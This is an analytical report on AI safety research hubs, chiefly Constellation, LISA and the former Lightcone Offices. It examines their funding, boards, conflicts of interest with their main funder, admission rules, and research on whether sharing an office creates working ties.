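Fees give a hub some income that depends on whether its users think the office is worth the price. Constellation's service income in 2023 equaled 38% of its spending. If its grants had stopped, it would have had to cut back sharply, but it might have kept a plainer office open for its paying members.

That percentage may make Constellation look more independent than it was. If half of its service income came from organisations that themselves relied on Open Philanthropy, the income it could count on would have fallen to 19% of its spending had Open Philanthropy left the field. The true proportion isn't known for either Constellation or LISA. If Arcadia pays for LASR Labs' desks at LISA out of its grant, for example, LISA will record a customer fee, even though the money came from the same funder as LISA's own grants.

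This funding still gives the hub more freedom than a direct grant would. Arcadia can spend its budget on a different office if LISA becomes noisy or expensive, and MATS has already rented its own premises in London. LISA therefore has to satisfy several tenants with different needs, but it can stay open if any one of them leaves.

Higher fees would be hard on newcomers. Constellation's service income for 2023 would pay the stipends and computing costs of only nine empirical Astra fellows on current terms. A hub that relied on fees would do better financially by giving spare desks to employees of AI companies or well-funded nonprofits than to people between a doctorate and a first job. LISA's founders could offer free places to short-term visitors only if somebody else paid for the desks.

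## Who governs the hubs and who is let in

Constellation and LISA are both charities, so each has a board that holds the final legal say, appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and answers to regulators. The chief executive and staff make most of the decisions a fellow would notice, including who gets a desk. The Charity Commission publishes the names of LISA's trustees. Constellation doesn't name its directors on its team page, so the best source for their names is its tax returns.

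### Constellation's board

American charities must list all their directors, paid or unpaid, on Form 990, along with their officers and best-paid staff. Lucido Data gives the names from Constellation's 2023 and 2024 returns without their titles. Nathaniel (Nate) Thomas, James Bregan, Tyler Storlie and Eli Rose appear in both years. William Zito appears only in 2023, and Alexander Beck only in 2024.

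The pay figures help to separate managers from directors. Thomas and Bregan each received about $280,000 in 2024, so they were senior managers, though either could also have been a director. Rose received nothing in 2023 or 2024, and Storlie received $3,382, all in 2023. A charity doesn't have to list an ordinary employee who earns so little, so Storlie and Rose were almost certainly directors or officers.

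A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the hubs' largest known funder, is also named Eli Rose. According to Coefficient Giving's page *Eli Rose*, he leads the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team and oversees its grants. He joined in 2020 from an educational technology company, where he was director of engineering. Open Philanthropy made its general support grants to LISA under that programme and described its two largest grants to Constellation as serving the same purpose.

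The two Eli Roses are probably one person, but the evidence is circumstantial. In 2023 the grantmaker became a trustee of EV US, the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. Nicole Ross, who now runs Constellation, was a fellow trustee. In 2026 MATS described him as a former programme director at Coefficient Giving who was founding a research organisation with Benjamin Chang, a resident at Constellation. He clearly knows people at the hub, but none of these biographies mentions a seat on its board, and Lucido Data doesn't give employers for the people it lists.

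If they are the same person, a member of the funder's capacity-building team helped govern Constellation in 2024, the year of its largest known grants. That overlap ended when Rose left Coefficient Giving, even if he is still a Constellation director. Constellation's return for 2025 will show who served on the board that year.

### A change of chief executive

Thomas ran Constellation until Ross took over as interim chief executive. Thomas had co-founded Redwood Research, Constellation's former parent, and led it for two years. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, which predates Ross's appointment, describes him as both chair of Redwood's board and chief executive of Constellation. Even after the two organisations separated, Thomas ran the hub while owing a duty to Redwood, one of its most prominent users. If Redwood wanted more rooms or a lower price, he had obligations on both sides.

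Constellation introduces Ross without saying when or why Thomas left the post. Ross previously led the convening team, which runs events and looks after the people who use the building. Before that, she worked at three central institutions of effective altruism: the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences; Coefficient Giving; and GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health. Alexandra Bates now leads the convening team, also on an interim basis, so two of the five people in Constellation's leadership group hold temporary posts. None of the three best-paid people in the 2024 return was on the team page in October 2026.

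The legal separation from Redwood may also have been less complete than it looked. Cause IQ classifies Constellation as a "subordinate organization" of Redwood. In American tax law, that term usually means a charity that shares its parent's tax exemption and is under the parent's general supervision. The label could be accurate or left over from when Constellation was a Redwood project.

Cause IQ also copied an entry from California's charity register that, in February 2025, marked Constellation's registration as delinquent and barred it from operating or soliciting for charitable purposes. California applies this status to charities with late or incomplete paperwork and lifts it once they catch up. The delinquent status suggests that Constellation's administration was struggling to keep up with its growth, but it isn't evidence that anyone misused money. Constellation now has a director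 of business operations, Katy Dybwad, who is responsible for finance, legal work and compliance.

### How many staff come from effective altruism

Constellation's team page listed 34 people in October 2026, 30 of them with a biography. The number with a background in effective altruism depends heavily on how they are counted.

Only Ross qualifies under a strict rule, which counts people who name a past employer that exists to build the movement or has been one of its main charity evaluators or funders. A looser rule also counts past jobs, fellowships and research posts at organisations that work on catastrophic risk and have drawn much of their money or staff from the movement. These include the Centre for the Governance of AI, MATS, Pivotal, the ERA Fellowship and the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The looser rule adds six people, bringing the total to seven of 34, or about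 a fifth. Four of the six work on research programmes, so fellows are more likely to meet them than to meet finance staff.

Both counts probably miss people. A biography of three or four sentences leaves out the student groups, donations, conferences and voluntary work through which many people take part in effective altruism. Ross's biography mentions "board governance" but not her time as a trustee of EV US. The biography of one events specialist describes helping people from underrepresented backgrounds into "high-impact careers", a phrase common in the movement, but doesn't name the employer. The finance lead sits on the boards of two animal charities, one of which, Wild Animal Initiative, has close ties to effective altruism. Neither count includes her, because a current board seat is not a past job.

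The rules can also count people with no interest in effective altruism, such as someone who spent a year at MATS for its good mentors. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what the staff believe. They do show that most of the people who run the building, from the chef to the data team, name no employer connected to the movement, while the person at the top names three.

### LISA's trustees and managers

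LISA has six trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The chair is Charles Ciumei, a senior barrister. The others are Ryan Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman, Andrew Sutton and Connor Campbell, who joined on 19 March 2026. The register doesn't list their employers.

Somo's *LISA Presents*, a listing for a talk by Kidd, describes him as co-executive director of MATS and a co-founder of LISA. LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* identifies Gleave as chief executive of FAR.AI and quotes him praising the community he found at LISA during a visit of several days. Gleave therefore runs one hub, FAR Labs, and helps to govern another.

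Kidd was one of LISA's six founding team members, and Henry Sleight of MATS sat on the advisory board. The founders also drew on their experience choosing mentors and participants for MATS when they decided whom to admit to the office. While MATS placed its extension fellows at LISA, it was one of the hub's largest customers, and Kidd both led MATS and helped run the hub. British charity law requires trustees to put the charity's interests first and to manage such conflicts, usually by leaving the room when the board discusses the other organisation. The conflict has lessened since MATS rented its own London office.

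LISA also has an advisory board, which has no legal control. Fox and colleagues wrote that it consisted of the heads of member organisations. Its first members, besides Sleight, were Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact and Callum McDougall of ARENA. They met often with LISA's managers, who wanted to know what the members needed and to keep them from leaving, so the board gave tenants a formal way to put pressure on management. Constellation describes no equivalent body. Its convening staff interview users about what works and what annoys them, and tenants have had to rely on staff to pass complaints upwards.

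For its first year and a half, LISA had no chief executive. Mike Brozowski ran operations and James Fox directed research. In early 2025 LISA advertised for one at £95,000 to £125,000 a year, with a deadline of 24 February. The chief executive would lead five full-time staff, report to the trustees, raise money and coordinate admissions. LISA considered an interest in catastrophic risks from AI critical. It also wanted someone who had raised money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, all of which have links to effective altruism. But the job included finding new donors, and LISA asked for experience of keeping a space "non-partisan".

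When LISA posted the advert on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader asked why an organisation that had managed without a boss now wanted one. The reason may be that LISA had registered as a charity that January, had a board to report to and was about to receive its largest grant so far. Two directors with separate responsibilities can run a small office, but trustees and funders usually want one person to hold responsible.

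By December 2026, Krzysztof Bar was LISA's chief executive. He may have been the candidate LISA chose in 2025, or a later appointment. Both former directors have moved on. The Future of Life Institute's *Mike Brozowski* lists Brozowski in an operations job at that institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox* lists Fox as the leader of that philanthropic organisation's AI Safety Science programme. Fox, who used to run research at LISA, which relied on grants, now works for a funder in the same field. Because the field is so small, many grantmakers will have worked with the people who apply to them.

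### Who gets a desk

Most fellows come to a hub through a programme and never apply for membership. The membership rules affect them mainly by determining who else works there and whether they can stay after the programme ends.

| | Constellation | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Continuing access is for established people and organisations | Residents need good past research in AI safety, or a convincing reference |
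| References | Not mentioned for members | From MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers |
| Fit | "Fit and theory of change" | Agreement with LISA's mission, and "cultural fit" |
| Reviewers | Convening staff help to evaluate applications | Staff and advisory board at first; the chief executive's job since 2025 includes coordinating admissions |

Constellation's wording comes from an advert for an entry-level job, *Program Coordinator (UX)*, whose duties included helping to evaluate membership applications. A theory of change is an account of how work is supposed to lead to the desired result, so someone applying to Constellation would need to explain how their research could make a catastrophe less likely. The advert doesn't say who makes the final decision, but Ross knows the process well because she used to lead the team responsible for it.

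The test is reasonable for a charity trying to reduce catastrophic risk, but it also narrows the range of opinion in the building. A computer scientist who thinks that talk of human extinction distracts from discrimination by today's AI systems would struggle to pass it, however good her research. Constellation's members therefore agree about the dangers of AI partly because people who already held similar views were more likely to be admitted.

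Fox and colleagues wrote that they wanted LISA's residents to have a good record and to show "humility and curiosity". They expected some of the research they supported to fail. LISA would review residents' work regularly, so admission was not permanent. Holders of its planned research fellowships would report on their progress every three months.

A track record is the easiest of these criteria to check, but it favours people who have already had a chance to do research in the field. References help newcomers only if they know someone whose opinion LISA trusts. A recent MATS participant could ask a mentor who had probably met LISA's staff. A physicist from a university with no AI safety group could offer a letter from her doctoral supervisor. LISA accepted such letters in principle, but the reviewers would know much less about the supervisor than about the MATS mentor.

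"Cultural fit" is the vaguest criterion and the most open to abuse. It can mean that a person is considerate in a shared kitchen, or that they think and talk like everyone else. LISA's *Membership overview* shows the managers trying to balance a diverse community with a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity" for the office. Admitting a committed critic of the field would make the community more diverse but probably less cohesive.

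The advisory board's part in admissions had similar advantages and risks. Hobbhahn could judge a proposal for testing AI models far better than a general office manager. But he also ran an organisation that did such testing, and might have been reluctant to give a desk to a competitor for the same grants and staff. Fox and colleagues don't mention a rule for such cases. The organisations already in the building also had an interest in keeping desks free for their own new employees.

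LISA doesn't require everyone to be a full-time resident. It expected many applications from researchers visiting London briefly and from people based in Britain who wanted to come in once or twice a week. When asked about legal and political researchers, LISA said there was "no rigid split" between technical and non-technical work and that it would judge each application by the same criteria. Visiting members can use the communal areas, book desks and join the hub's Slack workspace. Member organisations can reserve desks for their staff, apply for a private office and run programmes in the building.

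LISA can withdraw membership from anyone "in its complete discretion", including a single employee of a member organisation or a participant in a programme that is still running. An ARENA participant could lose access to the building halfway through the course, even if ARENA wanted her to stay. Any shared office needs a way to remove someone who harasses others or leaks private conversations, and acting quickly will sometimes protect people. But a fellow removed for annoying someone important has no stated right to a hearing, and her programme may be reluctant to argue with its landlord.

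### When funders sit close to the people they fund

In spring 2023, anonymous critics accused Redwood, which still ran Constellation, of being too close to Open Philanthropy. They wrote that one of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's four-person board and that another director was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. They also wrote that two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with another grantmaker there. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the space its staff used at Constellation.

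The critics argued that these ties might help explain why Redwood had received so much money so early. They also thought the ties gave Redwood less reason to publish results that outsiders could judge, since its main funder might already know its plans from working in the same building.

The critics had shown Redwood a draft and made corrections. Thomas replied that about a third of the money they had counted was for Constellation, not Redwood's own research, and that he expected most of Redwood's value to come later. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, thought the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. He said that his silence on other points didn't imply a view. Some of the critics then revised their opinion of one of Redwood's leaders as a researcher.

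These replies weaken the claim that the ties led to bad grants, because that claim depends on Redwood's research having been poor value. They don't address the complaint about the ties themselves. A board seat is a matter of record, but readers had only the critics' word for the personal relationships, and anonymous critics risk little if they are wrong. Their anonymity doesn't justify dismissing the complaint, though, because people who hope for grants from Open Philanthropy have good reason not to sign a criticism of it.

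A similar argument arose that year over EV US. When Rose and Zach Robinson joined its board, a reader pointed out that all four trustees were current or former Open Philanthropy staff and called this a "conflict of interest nightmare". Another reader defended the appointments, saying the board was too small for the crisis it faced and needed people at once. But hardly any trustees would be left to make decisions if everyone with a conflict stood aside, because two of the four also worked for Effective Ventures and one was already standing aside from matters related to FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

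Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of close relationships that overlap with their work and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they mentor. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other people who approve the grant about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw completely.

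The policy generally discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, but allows it under certain conditions. If Constellation's Eli Rose was the grantmaker, these rules would have required him to disclose his board seat before working on a grant to the hub, but not automatically to withdraw. The public summary describes the current policy in general terms, so it doesn't show what happened in any particular case or whether the same rules applied in 2023 and 2024.

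The rules also affect fellows. For instance, an Astra mentor from Coefficient Giving who later investigates a former fellow's grant application should declare the relationship. A grantmaker who has only eaten lunch with an applicant twice a week for a year is harder to classify. The two may not be close friends, but the grantmaker will have heard the applicant explain the project many times and will trust it more easily than a stranger's.

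Coefficient Giving defends close ties as a source of "useful context and information". This is a serious argument, because a new research group has few publications and its application will describe its plans as favourably as possible. A grantmaker who works nearby can find out whether the founders admit mistakes and have their colleagues' respect. In a field with few experienced researchers, a rule against knowing applicants would leave many decisions to people who understand the work less well.

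The argument is much weaker for board seats. A director has a duty of loyalty to the charity, which can conflict with a grantmaker's duty to judge it impartially. Coefficient Giving suggests that its staff become board observers instead, or give detailed feedback. Observers attend meetings but can't vote, so they learn nearly as much as directors without becoming responsible for the organisation's success.

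Close ties are also easier to justify for a first grant than for a large renewal. After several years, an independent reviewer can examine a hub's accounts and talk to its former fellows and member organisations. The reviewer might miss something that a regular visitor would notice, but would be more willing to ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

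## How sharing a building creates working ties

Like grantmakers, fellows get to know people in a hub by running into them at lunch, and some of those people can offer help or a job.

Suppose a fellow at Constellation has lost a morning to a training run that keeps crashing. In the kitchen she mentions it to someone from another organisation, who has seen the same error and fixes it in ten minutes. She could have emailed him, but only if she had known he existed, guessed he could help, and felt able to bother a stranger with a small question.

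Once a fellow has met a researcher from another organisation in the shared kitchen, she finds it easier to ask him her next question. After a few weeks he knows what she is working on, and she knows which of his projects is short of people. They might try a small experiment together, and he would see how she reacts when a result contradicts her theory. If his organisation is hiring, he can tell his manager things about her that a CV leaves out. If it isn't, he can still give her a reference. Most kitchen conversations lead to none of this, and a tie can stop developing at any of these steps.

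*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) distinguishes search costs, the effort of finding the right collaborator, from execution costs, the effort of doing the work together. A shared building lowers both. When a fellow leaves, execution costs rise again at once, but she doesn't have to find her collaborator again.

### Studies in which people did not choose their neighbours

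People who sit together often work together, but sometimes they sit together because they already wanted to work together. On the Jussieu science campus in Paris, labs in the same building used to be 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than other pairs of labs. But the campus had also grouped its labs by field, so that figure is weak evidence that sharing a building led to collaboration. To measure the effect of proximity itself, researchers need cases where people's own preferences didn't determine who sat where.

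The asbestos removal at Jussieu was such a case. A public agency began the work in 1997 and moved labs around the campus in five large waves over 17 years, often at short notice. The labs had little say in where they went. Catalini tracked the publications of 35,805 pairs of labs from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs in the same building and separated 248 others.

Two labs that became neighbours were 3.5 times more likely to publish together in a given year than they had been before. The starting point was very low, with only 0.4% of all pairs of labs collaborating in any one year. The moves weren't strictly random, and a powerful lab might have lobbied for a particular location. But joint work didn't start to rise before the moves, as it probably would have if labs had arranged to move next to their intended partners.

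Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 technology start-ups over 30 months in a setting more like an AI safety hub, a five-storey coworking building in the United States. When a room became free, the managers gave it to a company from the waiting list, so tenants couldn't pick their neighbours. To detect knowledge passing between two companies, the researchers recorded when one adopted website software that the other already used.

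Companies within 20 metres' walk of each other, or about two offices apart, were 2.5 percentage points more likely to pick up a tool in this way than companies further apart on the same floor. To test whether this was chance, Roche and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that labelled pairs as close at random, and only two produced an effect as large. The effect grew to 3.3 points when they counted only tools that the neighbour had used before it moved in. That makes it less likely that both companies had bought from the same salesperson at an event in the building.

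In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues assigned people at random. In early 2012, researchers at Harvard and its hospitals who wanted a $50,000 grant for work on medical imaging had to attend an evening event first. The organisers divided 402 participants between three nights, with four rooms a night. For 90 minutes, people in each room took turns standing by a poster of their own idea and reading the others.

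Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who came on the same night but were in different rooms. That 75% increase is large for an hour and a half together, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 112%. Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated that about 11 would have done so anyway, so the result rests on roughly eight extra pairs.

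### How near, and for how long

In the start-up building, companies more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than companies on different floors. Kitchens and other common areas extended this range somewhat. NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports an increase of over 4 percentage points for companies 21 to 30 metres apart that shared a common area, and no increase for those that didn't.

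These distances matter for LISA's planned move to King's Cross. Its six floors there will cover 82,000 square feet, slightly less than the start-up building's 100,000. A square floor of that size would be about 36 metres across, so two people at opposite ends could easily be out of range of each other, and most organisations would be on different floors. If hubs work like the start-up building, a fellow there will learn much more from the few teams nearest her desk than from everyone else combined, and where LISA puts the kitchens could matter as much as how many organisations it attracts.

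Shared meals may mix people less than hub managers hope. The start-up building held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people, and staff recorded people's order of arrival. Companies with rooms near each other went to more of the same lunches, and their employees were more likely to be within five places of each other in the queue. People apparently walked down to lunch with their neighbours. A fellow who does the same every day at Constellation could spend five months there and still know only the people who sit nearby.

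Joint work takes longer to appear than most fellowships last. Catalini found no rise in joint papers between Paris labs until two years or more after they became neighbours, but an Astra fellow stays for only five months. The delay should be shorter in AI safety, where researchers often need only computers and can publish without waiting for a journal. Teams at LASR Labs, for example, write and submit a paper in 12 weeks. Even so, counting papers by new collaborators on the last day of a fellowship would miss most of the joint work that began there.

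The Harvard researchers applied for grants together within about five weeks, but they had a deadline, and an application is much less work than a paper. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) tracked the publications of 306 of the participants from 2013 to 2018. On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than other pairs, even though they had submitted more joint grant applications.

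That is discouraging for one-off mixers, but a fellowship gives people many more chances to meet, and the Paris study suggests that long contact leads to joint papers. No study has tested contact of intermediate length, such as three to six months in the same office.

More encouragingly, collaboration in Paris did not fall significantly between labs that the moves had separated, although the estimates were noisy. Clancy, who writes a newsletter about research on innovation, argues that physical proximity matters a great deal for starting and consolidating a relationship but much less afterwards. If so, a fellow could leave Berkeley and keep working with the collaborators she had found there.

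However, labs at Jussieu were on average only 170 metres apart, and at most about 450, so former neighbours could still meet for coffee. A fellow who flies home to Brazil has only video calls, and she has usually known her neighbours for months, while some of the labs had been side by side for years. Even on one campus, separated labs gradually came to cite less similar literature, while labs that had been neighbours for five years or more cited literature that was 20% more similar than before.

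### Neighbours from the same field and from different ones

The studies disagree about who gains most from sitting together, but two found larger gains between neighbours who did different work. In the start-up building, sitting near another company raised the chance of adopting one of its tools by 3.7 percentage points when the two had different industries and business models. The increase was 2.3 points smaller when they were in a similar line of business. In Paris, most of the new collaboration came from pairs of labs that had shared few topics before the moves. Labs in the same field already knew of each other through journals and conferences.

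At Harvard, the extra grant applications came mainly from people in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Sharing a room raised their chance of applying together from 0.35% to 0.94%. But pairs from the same field who had talked at the event later wrote about one paper fewer together than similar pairs who hadn't, and they cited each other less. Lane and colleagues suggest they had come to see each other as competitors.

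Pairs whose fields partly overlapped wrote about 1.2 more papers together if they had talked. But only 1.9% of the pairs, or roughly 300, were in this group, and the confidence interval includes zero, so the estimate is too uncertain to guide office planning.

The time allowed may explain some of the disagreement. Two neurologists can write a joint application in a month because they share a vocabulary and know what reviewers want. A neurologist and an engineer need longer to find a problem that interests them both, but they are also less likely to have met without help.

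Nearly everyone at a hub works on risks from advanced AI, but they differ more in their methods. A governance fellow drafting a rule about testing AI models would probably learn more from sitting near someone who runs such tests than from sitting near another governance fellow who has read the same reports. Staff would need to make some effort to bring fellows together with people who work differently, because people from dissimilar companies in the start-up building were less likely to go to lunch together. Giving each cohort its own room helps fellows befriend each other but makes it harder for them to meet anyone else.

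New ties can also displace old ones. While the Paris labs were being moved around, they worked more with their neighbours, but their work with labs elsewhere on campus fell by a larger amount. A fellow who spends every lunch and dinner with people in the building has less time for her former supervisor or for researchers who have never visited a hub. She could end up working with the same number of people as before.

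### What carries over to a short fellowship

None of these studies followed people looking for a first job in a new field. The Paris study tracked whole labs, and 73% of the Harvard participants held faculty appointments. Roche and colleagues left out the ground floor of the start-up building, where individuals worked at shared desks in an open room, probably the arrangement most like a fellow's. The research is therefore stronger evidence for the early steps, such as meeting someone and learning which tools they use, than for the later steps of getting a reference or a job.

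The evidence for those later steps is mainly anecdotal. Aryan Bhatt worked closely with a mentor from Redwood Research during Astra, took a job there and now runs a team. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean told Constellation that they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. The scenario they began there became *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

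Both stories show that a fellowship can change a career. They are weaker evidence for the value of the shared office, because the important relationship in each began with the programme. An Astra fellow meets her mentor every week whether or not 200 other people use the building. The ties that only a hub can create are unplanned, like the conversation about the crashing training run. Such ties might be common and useful without producing an organisation that Constellation can name. They might also rarely go beyond friendly advice. Ben Pace, who helped run the Lightcone Offices, an earlier Berkeley hub, remarked that few new projects arose there.

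Programmes that last only a few months can learn from the Harvard event, where the organisers put up a poster for each person instead of relying on small talk. Each poster explained the research question, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed. A hub could do the same in the first week of every fellowship for the price of some printing, and the regulars would know early who needed their help.

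### What Constellation reports about jobs

Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including Redwood, METR, the three largest AI companies, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It does not give the size of the cohort or the number of former fellows it traced.

How much the percentage means would depend on the size of the cohort and how many of its members answered the survey. If 25 people in a cohort of 30 answered and 20 of them had jobs in the field, the rate would be 80% of respondents but only 67% of the cohort. People who don't reply to such surveys have often left the field. In a cohort of 20, one career change would move the result by five percentage points.

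The wording also varies. Advertising the 2026 round on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce wrote that 80% of the first cohort "landed" full-time jobs in AI safety after Astra, whereas Constellation's claim is about where fellows "now" work. Someone who took such a job in 2024 and left the field a year later would count under bruce's wording but not under Constellation's. Constellation made the same claim in its calls for both the January and the September 2026 cohorts, so it may not have checked again in between.

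A job in AI safety is also hard to define. An engineer at an AI company may spend half the week testing models for dangerous behaviour and the other half making them more useful to customers. Anthropic says it has hired over 35% of its past fellows, which is easier to check because the company knows who its employees are. But that figure leaves out fellows who went to work on safety elsewhere, so the two percentages don't show which programme does better.

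### How a high placement rate can go with a small effect

Even a complete and accurate placement rate would not measure how many fellows got their jobs because of the programme. Astra chooses people who want to work in AI safety and tests their skills before admitting them, so many would have found jobs in the field without it.

A hypothetical programme has 400 applicants. Sixty are very strong, and each has a 75% chance of getting a job in AI safety within two years without a fellowship. The other 340 each have a 10% chance. The programme fills all its 40 places from the strong group. Two years later, 32 of the 40 fellows, or 80%, work in AI safety.

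Without the fellowship, 30 of them would have had such jobs, so the programme added two people. If strong applicants instead had only a 30% chance of getting such jobs on their own, the programme would have added 20 people, but its advertisement would be the same.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 40 | 40 |
| Fellows with jobs in AI safety after two years | 32 | 32 |
| Fellows who would have had such jobs anyway | 30 | 12 |
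| People the programme added | 2 | 20 |
| Placement rate | 80% | 80% |

Comparing fellows with all the rejected applicants would be even more misleading. In the small-effect case, the 360 rejected applicants include 20 strong ones, 15 of whom find jobs, and 340 others, 34 of whom find jobs, for a total of 49, or about 14%. A fundraiser could truthfully write that fellows were nearly six times as likely as other applicants to end up in the field, even though the programme had raised their chances by only five percentage points.

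The hub's own effect is even smaller, because a fellowship also includes a mentor, a stipend, money for computing and help with the job search. Suppose 31 of the 40 would have found jobs with all of that while working from home. In the small-effect case, the office would then account for one job.

Placing a fellow in a job may not add a person to the field. If Redwood has one vacancy and hires a fellow, it turns down someone else who might have been nearly as good. A fellowship adds most when it produces people whom employers could not otherwise have found, or who start organisations that hire others.

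### Comparisons that would isolate the hub's effect

Astra has fellows at both Constellation and LISA, and both groups go through the same selection and receive the same kind of support. Comparing them would remove some of the differences that make placement rates hard to interpret.

If fellows in London and Berkeley go on to different jobs, the reason could be the cities rather than the offices. Fellows in London may have chosen to stay for a partner, and they are close to the AI Security Institute, while those in Berkeley are close to Redwood and METR. Constellation could deal with this by asking successful applicants whether they would be happy at either site and drawing lots among those who said yes. That would show whether one hub did more for fellows than the other, but not how either compared with having no hub.

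The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships offer a better test of that because they allow some fellows to work remotely. Fellows who work from home may be more experienced or have young children, so simply comparing them with fellows in the office would mislead here too. But when more fellows want desks at Constellation than it has room for, it could allocate the desks by lottery. Fellows who lost would keep their mentors, pay and computing budget, so the groups would differ mainly in whether they worked in the building. Some of those who lost would still come to events, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

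A programme that believes in its hub may not want to turn anyone away for a study, but it could still assign desks at random at almost no cost. As with the start-ups, the results would show how much it matters who a fellow sits next to.

Job placement is a poor outcome measure for studies of this size. A programme would need about 290 fellows in each group to reliably detect a rise in the placement rate from 70% to 80%, which would take many years of cohorts. Working ties are easier to study because each fellow could form one with any of the regulars, so 40 fellows and 200 regulars make 8,000 possible pairs.

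Even then, joint grant applications would be too rare to be a useful measure. At the rate for Harvard researchers in different rooms, only about 13 of the 8,000 pairs would apply together. A hub should count smaller things, such as who asked whom for help, who read whose draft and who agreed to be a referee. It should survey fellows on the first day as well as the last, because some will arrive with friends in the building. A third survey two years later would show which ties had lasted.

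## The Lightcone Offices and why they closed

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka ran the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. They closed the Offices after Habryka, in particular, had come to suspect that their work was doing harm. In an unusually frank account of running the hub, Pace remarked that few new projects arose there.

Their organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. Rationalists try to notice and correct errors in their own thinking, and many worried about AI years before most people in the industry did. In Berkeley they overlap with effective altruists but have their own writers and institutions. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) traces the Offices to interviews in which LessWrong users told the team that they needed collaborators and detailed feedback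 more than new website features. After a year of pandemic lockdown, an office seemed a good way to provide both.

### Use and cost

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the Offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. More than 100 had roughly permanent access. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (now FAR.AI), AI Impacts (which studies how AI is likely to develop) and Encultured (a start-up with an interest in AI safety). FAR.AI opened its own hub, FAR Labs, in the month the Offices closed. Participants in MATS, then called SERI MATS, also worked there, many for about two and a half months.

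Members paid nothing for their desks. Lightcone spent $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, which comes to $1.32 million a year. Staff time added about $75,000, bringing the annual total to just under $1.4 million. That is about $14,000 per regular member if there were 100 of them, and less if there were more.

Lightcone paid about one and a half times a normal rent for the offices, or roughly $280,000 a year extra. The team had started in a WeWork to test whether anybody wanted an office, then spent about a year looking for a permanent space, and often wanted the option to leave at two months' notice.

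Those figures are for an ordinary month. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum used them to estimate a total of about $2 million, Lightcone replied that the total was closer to $3 million, because it had rented a second floor for five or six months, which doubled the rent, and had spent more on food during that time. Based on Lightcone's total, the Offices cost closer to $2 million a year, or up to $20,000 per regular member.

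The team also ran two houses, called Lighthouses, where people could stay for up to three weeks while visiting the Offices or attending a nearby event. They worked more like holiday lets than group houses. One had closed by late January 2023, and the other was due to close a few months later, when its lease ended.

### Who could have a desk

According to Pace, the team invited people whose work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) it respected or found exciting. It also invited people and organisations in good standing in effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Their colleagues could come too. The team turned away people who had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and people it thought many members would find frightening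 or very unpleasant to work near.

Good standing meant things like widely read research or a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices in the last year. He had tried to act as a good custodian of the whole movement, so he might welcome the first effective altruist from some country even if that person's work didn't excite him.

Under this rule, winning one grant made it easier to win the next. A researcher with a large grant could get a free desk more easily, and there she would meet people who could recommend her for other grants. Someone with an equally good idea but no grant was less likely to get the desk or the recommendation. Constellation says it judges applicants by fit and theory of change, which at least concern the work itself.

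The rule also makes the Offices a poor place to study effective altruism's influence on outsiders, because many regulars already had a reputation in the movement or worked with someone who did. The SERI MATS participants would be a better group, but Lightcone published nothing about how their views changed.

### Why Habryka lost confidence

Habryka had thought the Offices were worth running because he believed the people they served, in effective altruism, AI alignment and the rationalist community, were broadly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He described supporting them as "pouring gas into this existing engine". The same support would do damage if these communities were heading in a bad direction.

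Habryka's trust had been falling for a while, and it fell much further when FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent effective altruist. Habryka thought the fraud was larger than the movement's other failures but similar in kind, because it showed the same willingness to mislead people for the sake of a good outcome. He also thought that people who worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better off if none of the three existed.

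Some of his criticisms were about the hubs, and he had written these down in October 2022, before the collapse. He believed that the arrival of the Lightcone Offices and Constellation, along with more money and status, had made the inner circles of the Bay Area community much worse. Although he knew almost everyone, he still worried about being left out of some important event or group.

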